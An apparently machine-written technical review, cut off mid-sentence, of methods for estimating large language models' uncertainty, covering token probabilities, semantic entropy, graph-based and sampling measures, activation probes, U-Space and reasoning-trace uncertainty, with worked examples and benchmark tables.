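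The preprint's scoring also sorts every response into correct, wrong or abstaining. If the question is about someone's birthday, the answer "Probably in the autumn" fits none of these categories well, though it may be true and useful. For longer texts, the preprint counts any response with at least one falsehood as an error, so a biography with one wrong date scores the same as a biography that is entirely invented. A model that learned to leave out only its doubtful details would gain nothing under this rule unless that removed every falsehood.

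## Estimating uncertainty from token probabilities and repeated samples

To decide when to abstain, a model could use the probability it gives its answer or how much the answer changes when it tries again, both of which come directly from generating text. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) call methods that need only one answer "single-pass" and methods that compare several answers "consensus-based". Consensus-based methods take more computation, partly because a second program often has to compare the answers.

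### The probability of a single answer

The simplest scores are the sequence probability and its length-normalised form, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Many papers instead report perplexity, the reciprocal of that mean, which ranks answers in the same order.

Normalising can hide an improbable word among probable ones. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as six tokens, with a probability of 0.20 for "Sydney" and 0.99 for each of the others. The sequence probability is 0.19, but the normalised score is 0.76. If the model had written only "Sydney", both scores would have been 0.20. MARS, one of the methods that Ou and colleagues tested, is meant to avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens that contribute most to the meaning.

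Neither score corrects for different wordings splitting the probability of one answer. If a model gives 0.40 to "Canberra" and 0.35 to "It's Canberra", each looks doubtful, although their combined probability is 0.75. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) adds up the probabilities of phrases in the same category and tracks the "unexpressed mass", the probability left outside all the categories. This suits applications with a fixed list of possible answers, such as five diagnoses, but nobody can list every answer to an open question.

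*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tokens, rather than whole answers, by shared prefixes and by the similarity of their embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning). With Qwen2.5-7B, the method scored 0.827 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, compared with 0.770 for plain probability. On TriviaQA the gain was smaller, from 0.891 to 0.902.

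### Semantic entropy step by step

Semantic entropy is the best-known method for estimating uncertainty on open-ended questions. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Nature* in 2024. It measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. Computing it takes four steps.

1. **Sample.** The model answers the same question several times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
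2. **Compare.** A smaller model trained to recognise entailment, often a version of DeBERTa, judges whether one answer implies another. It reads each answer together with the question, because "Paris" alone implies very little.
3. **Group.** Two answers share a group only if each implies the other. "She was born in Paris" implies "She was born in France", but the reverse doesn't hold, so these two stay apart.
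4. **Compute the entropy.** Each group $c_j$ gets a probability $p(c_j)$, and the score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_j p(c_j)\,\log p(c_j)$$

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to a question about a painter's birthplace. Seven mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Marseille. If each answer counts equally, the entropy over wordings is $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), the highest value that ten answers can give. Over meanings, it is

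$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

If the ten answers named ten different cities, the first number would stay the same, but the second would rise to 2.30. The second would fall to zero if all ten answers meant Paris.

Comparing all pairs of ten answers in both directions takes 90 entailment checks. Comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group can reduce this number. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) drops the entailment model and clusters the answers by the distances between their embeddings. Training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the hidden state of a single answer also saves time.

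In the fourth step, the probability of a group can be either its share of the sampled answers, which requires only text, or a sum of sequence probabilities. This choice can matter more than the grouping. In a worked example from *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) asked a model ten times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It answered Saudi Arabia five times and Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq once each. The table applies three weightings to their published probabilities to show how much the results can differ. All entropies are in nats.

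| Weighting | Share of Saudi Arabia | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Sequence probability, each distinct answer once | 0.61 | 1.24 |
| Sequence probability, repeats added | 0.89 | 0.52 |

Vipulanandan and colleagues use the last weighting. The model gave "Saudi Arabia" a probability of 0.58, and their calculation adds this number five times, once for each copy in the sample. Likely answers already appear more often in the sample, so weighting every copy by its probability counts that probability twice and makes the model look more certain than it is. A threshold chosen with one weighting therefore can't be used with another.

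### Measures that do without strict groups

Sorting answers into groups forces a yes-or-no decision about whether partly overlapping answers belong together. Several variants use degrees of similarity instead. According to *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), Kernel Language Entropy computes an entropy from a matrix of similarities, which preserves partial similarities that strict grouping discards.

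Graph-based measures treat each sampled answer as a point and connect each pair with a weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (same meaning). They need no token probabilities, so they also work with models that reveal only text. The degree measure, Deg, is the average dissimilarity over all ordered pairs of $n$ answers, with each answer also paired with itself:

$$\mathrm{Deg} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}$$

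In the painter's birthplace example, with weights of exactly 0 or 1, this gives $1 - (7^2+2^2+1^2)/100 = 0.46$, which is the chance that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, disagree. EigV estimates the number of separate clusters from the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the points connect. It gives exactly 3 here, but would give a fractional value if the answers partly overlapped. NumSet counts the groups.

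All these measures score the question, whereas SelfCheckGPT, which also works from text alone, scores a particular answer. The model generates that answer and several more samples, and SelfCheckGPT measures how well each sample agrees with the answer. In the birthplace example, "Paris" would get much more agreement than "Marseille", although the semantic entropy is the same for both.

Some methods combine agreement with probability. Semantic Density weights the distances between answers by the probabilities of those answers. CoCoA multiplies an uncertainty score $u(y)$ for the chosen answer, such as its negative log-probability, by the answer's average dissimilarity to $M$ samples:

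$$U(y) = u(y)\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - s(y, y_i)\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. An unusual wording of a stable answer gets a low uncertainty score, because the uncertainty from its low probability is multiplied by a dissimilarity close to zero. An answer that is improbable and also differs from the samples gets a high score.

### Answers that the sample missed

If a language model gives a meaning a probability of 10%, ten samples will miss it about 35% of the time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) calculates that, under a simple model in which a few meanings are common and the rest rare, ten samples should be expected to miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four. When samples miss meanings, entropy computed from the counts tends to be too low.

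The usual correction relies on the estimator behind the singleton bound for pretraining. If $f_1$ of the meanings appear exactly once among $n$ samples, the estimated coverage, or share of the model's probability that belongs to meanings already seen, is

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) describes how the Chao-Shen estimator uses this number. It shrinks each observed share $\hat p_k$ to $\hat C \hat p_k$, which leaves room for unseen answers, and then gives extra weight to meanings that the sample could easily have missed:

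$$\hat H = -\sum_k \frac{\hat C\hat p_k \log(\hat C \hat p_k)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_k)^n}$$

For the birthplace question only Marseille appears once, so the estimated coverage is 0.9 and the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.00 nats.

The correction is unreliable with so few samples. In the oil example, five of the six countries appear only once, so the estimated coverage is only 50%. But the six answers' sequence probabilities add up to 0.94, so at most 6% of the probability lies elsewhere. When token probabilities are available, the missing probability can therefore be measured instead of estimated. The method in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* calculates how much probability a limited search has missed and allows for the possibility that it belongs to an unseen meaning.

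News reports in October 2026 presented a University of Miami method as an advance on this problem. Finance.ua's *Ученые разработали метод, который может научить ИИ говорить «я не знаю»*, a Russian-language account of a Tech Xplore article, describes a check on the stability of token probabilities and a statistical estimate of unseen answers. It mentions 116 experiments on Mistral, Falcon and Llama models, which match those of Vipulanandan and colleagues, but their main equations address the stability of the probabilities and not the unseen answers.

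Their method asks how much the probability of each sampled answer would shift under a small disturbance. It borrows the mathematics for this from quantum physics, where perturbation theory describes how a system responds to a slight change, but it runs on an ordinary computer. An answer with probability $p$ gets an instability score $U(p)$, and the method then replaces $p$ with

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{q}\Bigl\{-\log\bigl(q^2+(1-q)^2\bigr) - \frac{\lambda}{U(p)}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Bigr\}$$

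The first term pulls the adjusted probability $q$ towards 0.5, the most uncertain value. The second term keeps $q$ near $p$ by penalizing the KL divergence between them, with weight $\lambda$. An unstable probability has a large $U(p)$, which weakens the second term and lets $q$ move further from $p$. The method then groups the answers by meaning and computes quadratic Rényi entropy, $-\log\sum_j p(c_j)^2$, instead of the usual Shannon entropy.

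Vipulanandan and colleagues' explanation of their worked example doesn't match its numbers. They attribute the lower final entropy, 0.30 nats against 0.52 for ordinary semantic entropy, to their adjustment for unstable probabilities. But Rényi entropy of this kind can never exceed Shannon entropy, and it is already 0.23 nats with the unadjusted probabilities, so the adjustment raised it. They also write that Saudi Arabia gained probability, but their table shows a fall from 0.888 to 0.859. The arithmetic agrees with the stated aim of making unstable estimates less confident, so the error is in the interpretation and not necessarily in the method.

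Over the 116 experiments, the method usually ranked right and wrong answers better than its competitors, including semantic entropy and P(True). This evidence comes from win rates, which don't show how large the margins were. The models had between one and thirteen billion parameters, and Vipulanandan and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently. The method also needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with many commercial systems.

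### How the methods compare

LM-Polygraph, an open-source toolkit, exists partly because results from separate papers are hard to compare. Panov, Shelmanov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, describe it as a collection of more than forty methods with a large shared benchmark. Ou and colleagues separately compared 21 methods on TriviaQA, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and the programming tasks of HumanEval. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA when the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

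| Method | Model output needed | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | One answer | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| Perplexity | One answer | 0.710 | 0.821 | 0.628 | 0.606 |
| P(True) | One answer and a judgement | 0.650 | 0.858 | 0.523 | 0.487 |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Several answers | 0.650 | 0.736 | 0.796 | 0.833 |
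| NumSet | Several answers | 0.701 | 0.757 | 0.809 | 0.831 |
| EigV | Several answers | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.815 | 0.836 |
| Deg | Several answers | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.836 |

Ou and colleagues conclude that Deg and EigV consistently outperform the other methods. This is true of their average ranking, but results depend on the model more than the average suggests. EigV scores 24 points higher than sequence probability on Llama-3.2-3B but 9 points lower on Qwen3-4B, even though sequence probability needs only one answer. P(True) has the best score in the table on Qwen3-4B and is no better than guessing on Llama-3.2-3B. A method chosen from the results for one model could easily be the wrong choice for another.

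Counting distinct meanings does almost as well as EigV on all four models and slightly better than semantic entropy. At least for short trivia answers, more elaborate mathematics adds little once a program has compared the answers.

On the other tasks, the consensus-based methods lose much of their advantage. With Qwen3-4B, EigV has an AUROC of 0.52 on GSM8K and 0.48 on HumanEval, which is about chance level. Entailment models are trained on ordinary sentences, so they may be unreliable for checking whether two programs do the same thing. HumanEval also has only 164 problems, and this model's AUROCs there mostly have margins of error of plus or minus four or five points, so many of the differences between methods are too small to be meaningful.

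All four models in the table are small. Ou and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, through its commercial interface. On average, the methods did better with DeepSeek-V3 than with the small models on TriviaQA and GSM8K, but worse on HumanEval.

### Why the rankings are fragile

Several of the published results suggest that a ranking can reflect the evaluation as much as the methods. For example, Ecc, a third graph-based measure, has an AUROC between 0.26 and 0.37 on TriviaQA for the four small models. These values are well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the scores still carry information, and reversing them would give an AUROC of 0.74 on both Llama models. The comparison may have used Ecc with the wrong sign.

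The overall ranking also averages seven metrics, two of which, AURC and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, are practically the same. The second uses accuracy in place of the error rate, and the two add up to almost exactly 100% for each method, so the ranking counts the same property twice.

Some methods also seem to have scored different answers from the rest. The results for most methods suggest that Qwen3-4B answered only about 4% of the GSM8K problems correctly. At an accuracy of $a$, even a perfect ranking of the answers gives an average accuracy under rejection of only $a(1-\ln a)$, which is 17% here. But P(True) reaches 38% and verbalised confidence 31%. This is possible only if more of the answers they scored were right, perhaps because these methods used a different prompt. Comparing them with semantic entropy on this task therefore mixes differences in answer accuracy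 with differences in uncertainty estimation.

Errors in the correctness labels can make an uncertainty method look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues highlighted the role of answer length in 2025. Some automatic graders mark long answers wrong too often, for example because they require a close match with a short reference. Sequence probability also tends to be lower for long answers, so it gets credit for predicting the grader's mistakes.

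A grader biased against long answers can make an uninformative score look useful. In a set of 50 short and 50 long answers, with 30 right in each group, a score that ranks every short answer above every long one and otherwise carries no information has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects 10 of the 30 right long answers, the measured AUROC rises to 0.60. Random grading errors usually pull AUROC towards 0.5, so they can hide a good method. Comparing the labels with human judgements separately for short and long answers would reveal the bias, but a larger benchmark would not remove it.

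### When a model repeats the same error

If a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if it had answered "Canberra" every time. The other measures based on agreement fail in the same way. Deg is zero, the estimated coverage is 100%, and CoCoA multiplies the uncertainty from the token probabilities by zero. Token probabilities seldom help either, because a model that gives the same answer every time has usually assigned it a high probability. If the probability of "Sydney" were only 0.75, ten identical answers would occur about 6% of the time. Further samples only make the estimate of the model's answer distribution more precise.

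Axios' *Battling AI's error problem* (2024) reports that Farquhar and his colleagues, who invented semantic entropy, set out to detect only confabulations, which they define as "arbitrary and incorrect answers". It also reports that Farquhar considers "hallucination" too broad a term to be useful. Vipulanandan and colleagues likewise distinguish confabulations both from errors that a model has learned from widespread misconceptions and from systematic failures of reasoning. These other kinds of error can recur in every sample.

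Even recent models often repeat the same wrong answer across samples. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, about one in eight of the answers that passed Gemini 3 Pro's consistency check was wrong. Consistency checks can also make a model look uncertain when it isn't, because a question with several valid answers produces samples that vary widely in meaning even when the model knows all of those answers.

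Detecting an error that a model repeats across samples requires information from outside those samples. MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes a measure called total uncertainty, which adds an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to a standard measure of aleatoric uncertainty to catch confidently wrong answers. A related approach, cited in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, compares how similar a model's answers are to one another with how similar they are to other models' answers. If one model always names Sydney as Australia's capital and the others name Canberra, the disagreement reveals an error that repeated sampling would miss. However, models that have learned the same misconception from similar training text will still agree, and running several models takes more compute for every question.

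## Estimating uncertainty from a model's internal activations

Activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, may reveal an error that the model repeats in every sample. Most methods use the hidden state, the vector for one token after one layer. Reading it adds almost no computation because the model produces it anyway. The difficulty is finding which pattern in thousands of numbers indicates an error.

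### How to build a probe

A probe learns this pattern from examples.

1. **Collect.** The model answers a set of questions, and a program stores the hidden state at a chosen layer and token for each answer. Common choices of token are the last one of the question and the last one of the answer.
2. **Label.** A comparison with reference answers, or a second model, marks each answer right or wrong.
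3. **Fit.** Logistic regression finds a weight for each entry of the hidden state $h$, and a constant $b$, so that
$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$
is close to 1 for wrong answers and close to 0 for right ones. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. **Test.** The probe scores new answers, and AUROC measures how well it ranks them.

The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it. A mass-mean probe requires no fitting because its direction is the average state of the wrong answers minus the average state of the right ones. Some teams instead use a small neural network, which can learn more complicated patterns.

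Researchers need to choose the layer on data separate from the test set, because if they try sixty layers and report the best test score, part of that score is luck. The choice of token also determines what the probe can measure. A probe applied at the end of the question runs before the model has produced an answer, so it gives the same score to every answer the model might sample. It can identify questions the model tends to get wrong, but it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

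### Semantic entropy probes

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid the expense of labelling answers by training a probe to predict semantic entropy. For each question, they store the hidden state for one greedy answer, sample ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and compute the entropy over their meanings. They divide the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, using the threshold that keeps the scores in each group closest to the group's mean. For entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.5 and 2.0, the threshold would fall between 0.3 and 1.5. The probe is a logistic regression trained to predict a question's group from the hidden state.

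After training, the probe needs only one answer per question, whereas semantic entropy usually requires five to ten. It can also run before the model writes anything, because the last token of the question already carries some of the signal. Kossen and colleagues tested the method on four question-answering datasets with models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families. On unfamiliar tasks, their probes detected hallucinations better than probes trained on correctness, but less well than semantic entropy itself. The researchers suggest that semantic entropy is easier to read from the hidden state because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

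The labels, like semantic entropy itself, miss errors that the model makes consistently. If the model gets a question wrong in the same way every time, the question goes into the low-entropy group, and the probe learns to predict low entropy from the corresponding hidden state. A probe trained on correctness would at least have that example labeled as an error.

### Detecting invented names in long answers

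A single score is of little use for an answer of several paragraphs, because most of its statements may be right. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe that scores every token as the model writes it. They focused on entities, such as people, organisations, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear beginning and end in the text, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence.

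The training data came from a set of prompts about ten times the size of LongFact, an existing collection of 2,280 prompts. Models wrote detailed answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The last two labels counted as hallucinated. The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. Using the highest score suits errors that only one token reveals, as in "born in 2002", where the final digits may be the only wrong part. Training therefore shifts gradually from fitting every token to fitting the highest-scoring token of each entity.

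On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text. Adding LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to the model's weights, raised the AUROC to 0.90. Unlike the linear probe alone, the adapters can change what the model writes, so training penalises departures from the model's original behaviour.

The labels are noisy. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Obeso and colleagues also inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling procedure found 729 of the 904 errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If 10 of every 100 entities were invented, an annotator with these error rates would flag about 8 invented entities and 14 genuine ones. The training prompts were meant to produce many inventions, so a larger share of the flags there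 should be correct, but a probe trained on such labels may still learn to flag real names that are hard to find online.

### Features for known and unknown entities

A probe can pick up any pattern that accompanies errors, whether or not the model uses it. Interpretability researchers look for directions in the activations that do affect the output, and call them features. Obeso and colleagues credit both Ferrando and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic, 2025) with finding features that indicate whether a model knows an entity. These features also help determine whether the model attempts an answer or abstains. Researchers test for such an effect by strengthening or suppressing a feature while the model runs and observing whether the model's behaviour changes.

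This suggests how a model could confidently invent an answer. Recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact about the person. Suppose a user asks for the title of a researcher's dissertation. The researcher's name appeared in the training data often enough to activate the "known" feature, but the model did not learn the title. The feature would still favour answering, and the model could only produce a plausible title. A probe that relied on the same feature would classify the invented title as reliable.

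### U-Space and the directions of doubt

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, look for uncertainty without any labelled answers. They start with published lists of words for doubt, such as "unclear" and "dubious", and words for certainty, such as "undisputed". For each word they calculate a direction in the hidden state that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce it. Leaving out a fixed rescaling, the direction for word $a$ at layer $\ell$ is

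$$g_a = \bar J_\ell^{\top} W_U^{\top} e_a$$

Here $e_a$ selects the word from the vocabulary, and the matrix $W_U$ turns the model's final vector into a score for every token. The average Jacobian matrix $\bar J_\ell$ describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ changes the final vector. Estimating it requires only ordinary text, and for one of the three models the researchers used 100 Wikipedia passages.

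They sort the words into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. In each category, they subtract the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction, which removes what the two sets of words have in common. The four resulting directions, adjusted to be perpendicular, span the subspace they call U-Space.

To score an answer, they take the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning, about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and measure its coordinates along the four directions. With $\hat\alpha$ for these coordinates scaled to unit length, the score is

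$$A = \bigl\lVert \ln(1+e^{2\hat\alpha}) \bigr\rVert, \qquad S = A \cdot \bar H$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities during the reasoning. A state that points equally along all four doubt directions has $A = 2.63$, and a state that points the opposite way has $A = 0.63$. Because of the scaling, $A$ depends on where the state points within the subspace and ignores how much of the state lies in it.

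The researchers tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1, which are open-weight reasoning models with roughly 24 to 31 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) and TriviaQA. The twelve baselines included the length of the reasoning, because wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning. To control for length, the researchers also sorted the answers into ten groups by reasoning length, calculated AUROC within each group and averaged the results. The table gives selected scores, first for all answers and then with this length control.

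| Score | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning length | 0.701 → 0.521 | 0.677 → 0.527 | 0.678 → 0.523 |
| Average entropy $\bar H$ | 0.683 → 0.661 | 0.728 → 0.689 | 0.608 → 0.626 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.683 → 0.658 | 0.694 → 0.686 | 0.658 → 0.635 |
| TokUR | 0.751 → 0.651 | 0.683 → 0.613 | 0.655 → 0.542 |
| $A$ alone | 0.731 → 0.663 | 0.715 → 0.667 | 0.685 → 0.676 |
| Full score $S$ | 0.732 → 0.684 | 0.743 → 0.710 | 0.657 → 0.683 |

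With length control, the full score beat the strongest baseline on all three models, by 1.9 to 4.7 points. Without length control, TokUR, which measures how the token probabilities change when random noise disturbs the weights, did better than the full score on Gemma 4, and counting the reasoning tokens did better on Magistral 1.1. The uncontrolled figures matter in practice because someone who only wants to catch errors has no reason to ignore length. The controlled figures are better evidence that the hidden state adds information of its own.

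Braun and colleagues also checked whether the method only detects written doubt. Counting doubt words in the reasoning gave AUROCs of only 0.559 to 0.634 before they controlled for length. In the 77% of Gemma 4's traces that contained no doubt words, the full score still reached an AUROC of 0.686 after they controlled for length.

In another experiment, they inserted up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3, ...") between a simple question and its fixed answer. Scores that average over tokens fell, because counting is predictable, while scores that add up over tokens rose. $A$ changed modestly and then levelled off. The full score multiplies $A$ by an average entropy, which fell, so irrelevant text could make the model look more certain.

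Adding the doubt directions to Qwen3.5's hidden states made the model hesitate even on simple questions. The paper presents this as evidence that the directions shape behaviour as well as correlating with it. The evidence is weaker than it may appear, because the method chose directions that tend to make words of doubt more likely. The experiment shows that adding the directions produces doubt, but not how much they affect the model's answers when they aren't added.

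### Following uncertainty through a chain of thought

An uncertainty score calculated only at the end of the reasoning comes too late to be used to stop a bad attempt. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates uncertainty at every token and studies how it develops. The method uses output probabilities and gradients rather than hidden states, but calculating the gradients still requires access to the model's weights.

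Three measures track the model's uncertainty through its chain of thought. The first is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. The second is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token, which is highest when the model is equally likely to choose that token or another. The third approximates epistemic uncertainty by the squared size of the gradient of $p$, which indicates how much small changes to the model's weights would change $p$. Applying each measure to both the next token and the model's eventual answer gives six curves per chain of thought. Five numbers summarise each curve: its averages over the early, middle and late parts, its overall slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A classifier learns to predict from these 30 numbers whether the final answer is correct.

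The main baseline, Self-Certainty, averages how far the token probabilities are from uniform. The table compares its AUROC with that of the new profiles, using logistic regression. ProntoQA contains short logic problems.

| Model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, Self-Certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
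| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

A second baseline, Circuit-Based Reasoning Verification, classifies reasoning using the model's internal computation graph. Its published AUROC for Llama 3.1 on GSM8K was 0.702, compared with 0.783 for the profile. Part of the profile classifier's advantage over Self-Certainty may come from labels, because it trains on labelled answers from the same dataset and Self-Certainty uses none. On ProntoQA, two of the five models gave results close to chance.

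The first 300 tokens were enough for an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K. How early that is depends on the model, since 300 tokens may be a small part of one chain of thought and nearly all of another. If the result holds for long reasoning, a system could abandon doubtful attempts and start again instead of finishing them.

Incorrect reasoning generally had higher uncertainty throughout, but the paper is inconsistent about how the uncertainty changes. Its abstract reports that uncertainty falls more steeply and less linearly during correct reasoning, whereas its discussion associates a steeper and more linear slope with incorrect reasoning. The detailed analysis mostly supports a steeper decline during correct reasoning. It also finds that correct traces were more linear in Llama 3.1, while incorrect traces were more linear in the models trained specifically to reason. A classifier can learn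 a separate pattern for each model, but no single shape distinguishes correct from incorrect reasoning in all of them.

The gradient measure was higher for the individual steps in incorrect reasoning than in correct reasoning, but lower for the final answer. Grünefeld and colleagues interpret this as a model taking unfamiliar steps to reach a wrong answer that resembles its training data. This would help explain why wrong answers can look certain, although the researchers acknowledge that the approximations behind the measure can't be strictly verified.

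### How well probes transfer

A probe's AUROC on new questions from the benchmark it was trained on can poorly predict its performance on other benchmarks. Braun and colleagues fitted several kinds of probe on 256 labelled answers from one benchmark, used 256 more to choose the settings, and applied each probe unchanged to the other three benchmarks. The table gives the AUROC of the linear probe on Gemma 4, without length control.

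| Fitted on | MMLU-Pro | Omni-MATH | SuperGPQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.812 | 0.695 | 0.590 | 0.679 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.705 | 0.837 | 0.655 | 0.591 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.619 | 0.836 | 0.810 | 0.490 |
| TriviaQA | 0.711 | 0.717 | 0.501 | 0.781 |

The probe fitted on SuperGPQA did as well on olympiad mathematics as the probe fitted on olympiad mathematics itself, but did no better than chance on trivia. Transfer between two datasets sometimes worked much better in one direction than the other. On Qwen3.5, a linear probe fitted on Omni-MATH scored 0.837 on MMLU-Pro, but one fitted on MMLU-Pro scored only 0.531 on Omni-MATH.

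Across the three models, linear and neural-network probes averaged between 0.754 and 0.818 on the benchmarks they were fitted on and between 0.597 and 0.691 on the others, a loss of 9.8 to 22.1 points. Some of the largest losses came from the two neural-network probes fitted on TriviaQA for Gemma 4. Both scored exactly 0.500 on all three other benchmarks, which suggests that they gave every answer the same score. Without TriviaQA as a source, the worst average loss would still be about 19 points.

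Mass-mean probes lost only 1.4 to 4.1 points, so the failures of the other probes don't mean that the hidden state lacks a general signal. A flexible classifier that weighs thousands of entries using only 256 examples can easily fit patterns peculiar to one benchmark. A mass-mean probe is less able to do so because it uses only the difference between two averages. Liang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *U-Space*, found that information about correctness is redundant. They split the hidden state into the part that most affects the token probabilities and the remainder. A probe could predict correctness from the remainder alone, but adding the remainder to the first part barely helped. Many directions may therefore work equally well on one benchmark but differ in how well they work on others.

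U-Space transfers by design because it is not fitted to any benchmark. Its full score roughly tied with transferred mass-mean probes on Gemma 4 and beat them by 5.6 points on Qwen3.5. On Magistral 1.1 it was 2.9 points behind the probes, and only $A$ by itself matched them. With length control, the full score beat the probes on all three models. But probes fitted and tested on the same benchmark usually did better than U-Space, so labelled examples are still valuable when future questions will resemble them.

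The comparison doesn't test the claim that semantic entropy probes transfer better, because its linear probe, though named after Kossen and colleagues, was fitted on correctness labels. The entity probes of Obeso and colleagues provide more evidence for a general signal, because they were trained only to flag invented entities but also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems. Probes trained on long answers worked well on short ones, but those trained on short answers worked poorly on long ones. Varied training text may therefore matter as much as the kind of probe.

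### Truth, familiarity or difficulty

A high AUROC shows that a probe's score correlates with errors, but not which property the probe detects. The probe could be detecting that a question is hard, a name is unfamiliar or a statement is false, and these properties occur together on most benchmarks.

A semantic entropy probe that reads the last token of the question runs before the model has generated an answer, so it can't be measuring whether that answer is true. It must rely on the question and how the model is likely to answer it, so its output is close to a measure of how difficult the question is for that model.

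The entity probes seem to detect, at least partly, whether names are familiar to the model. A probe trained on one model can detect hallucinations when that model reads text written by another. The reading model's activations don't contain the writing model's uncertainty, so the probe must use what the reading model represents about the names, or signs in the text itself. Obeso and colleagues see this as evidence of general patterns of hallucination, but we would also expect this result if the reading model's activations simply distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

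A probe may also measure something other than uncertainty, such as the length of the model's reasoning. In the experiments on Gemma 4, the linear probe fitted on TriviaQA scored 0.711 on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.461 among answers of similar length. Nearly all of its apparent success on MMLU-Pro came from distinguishing short reasoning from long.

Common misconceptions and obscure facts could help show whether a probe detects truth or familiarity. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false but combines familiar names, so a truth probe should flag it and a familiarity probe should accept it. The results should be reversed for the correct birthplace of a little-known painter. Comparing right and wrong answers that the same model gave to the same question can rule out difficulty as an explanation, since the question is equally hard in both cases.

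## Telling an ambiguous question from missing knowledge

A model's answers may vary because it doesn't know the right answer or because the question has several. Suppose a user asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and the model gives the Royalists and the Parliamentarians a probability of 0.5 each. The user then asks for the year of an obscure battle, and the model gives 1643 and 1644 a probability of 0.5 each. The entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats in both cases. But the model can safely name either faction, or both, whereas it should look up the year of the battle or decline to answer.

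*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) drew 200 samples per question to test whether a model's answers vary more when it doesn't know the answer. The entropy of the samples had some predictive power, but larger models often wrote several different correct programs for the same HumanEval task. The paper concluded that entropy is not a robust measure of whether a model knows an answer, especially as models grow.

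### Splitting entropy among several models

The standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty compares several models. Let $p_\theta$ be the answer probabilities of a model with weights $\theta$, and $\bar p$ their average over the models. Then

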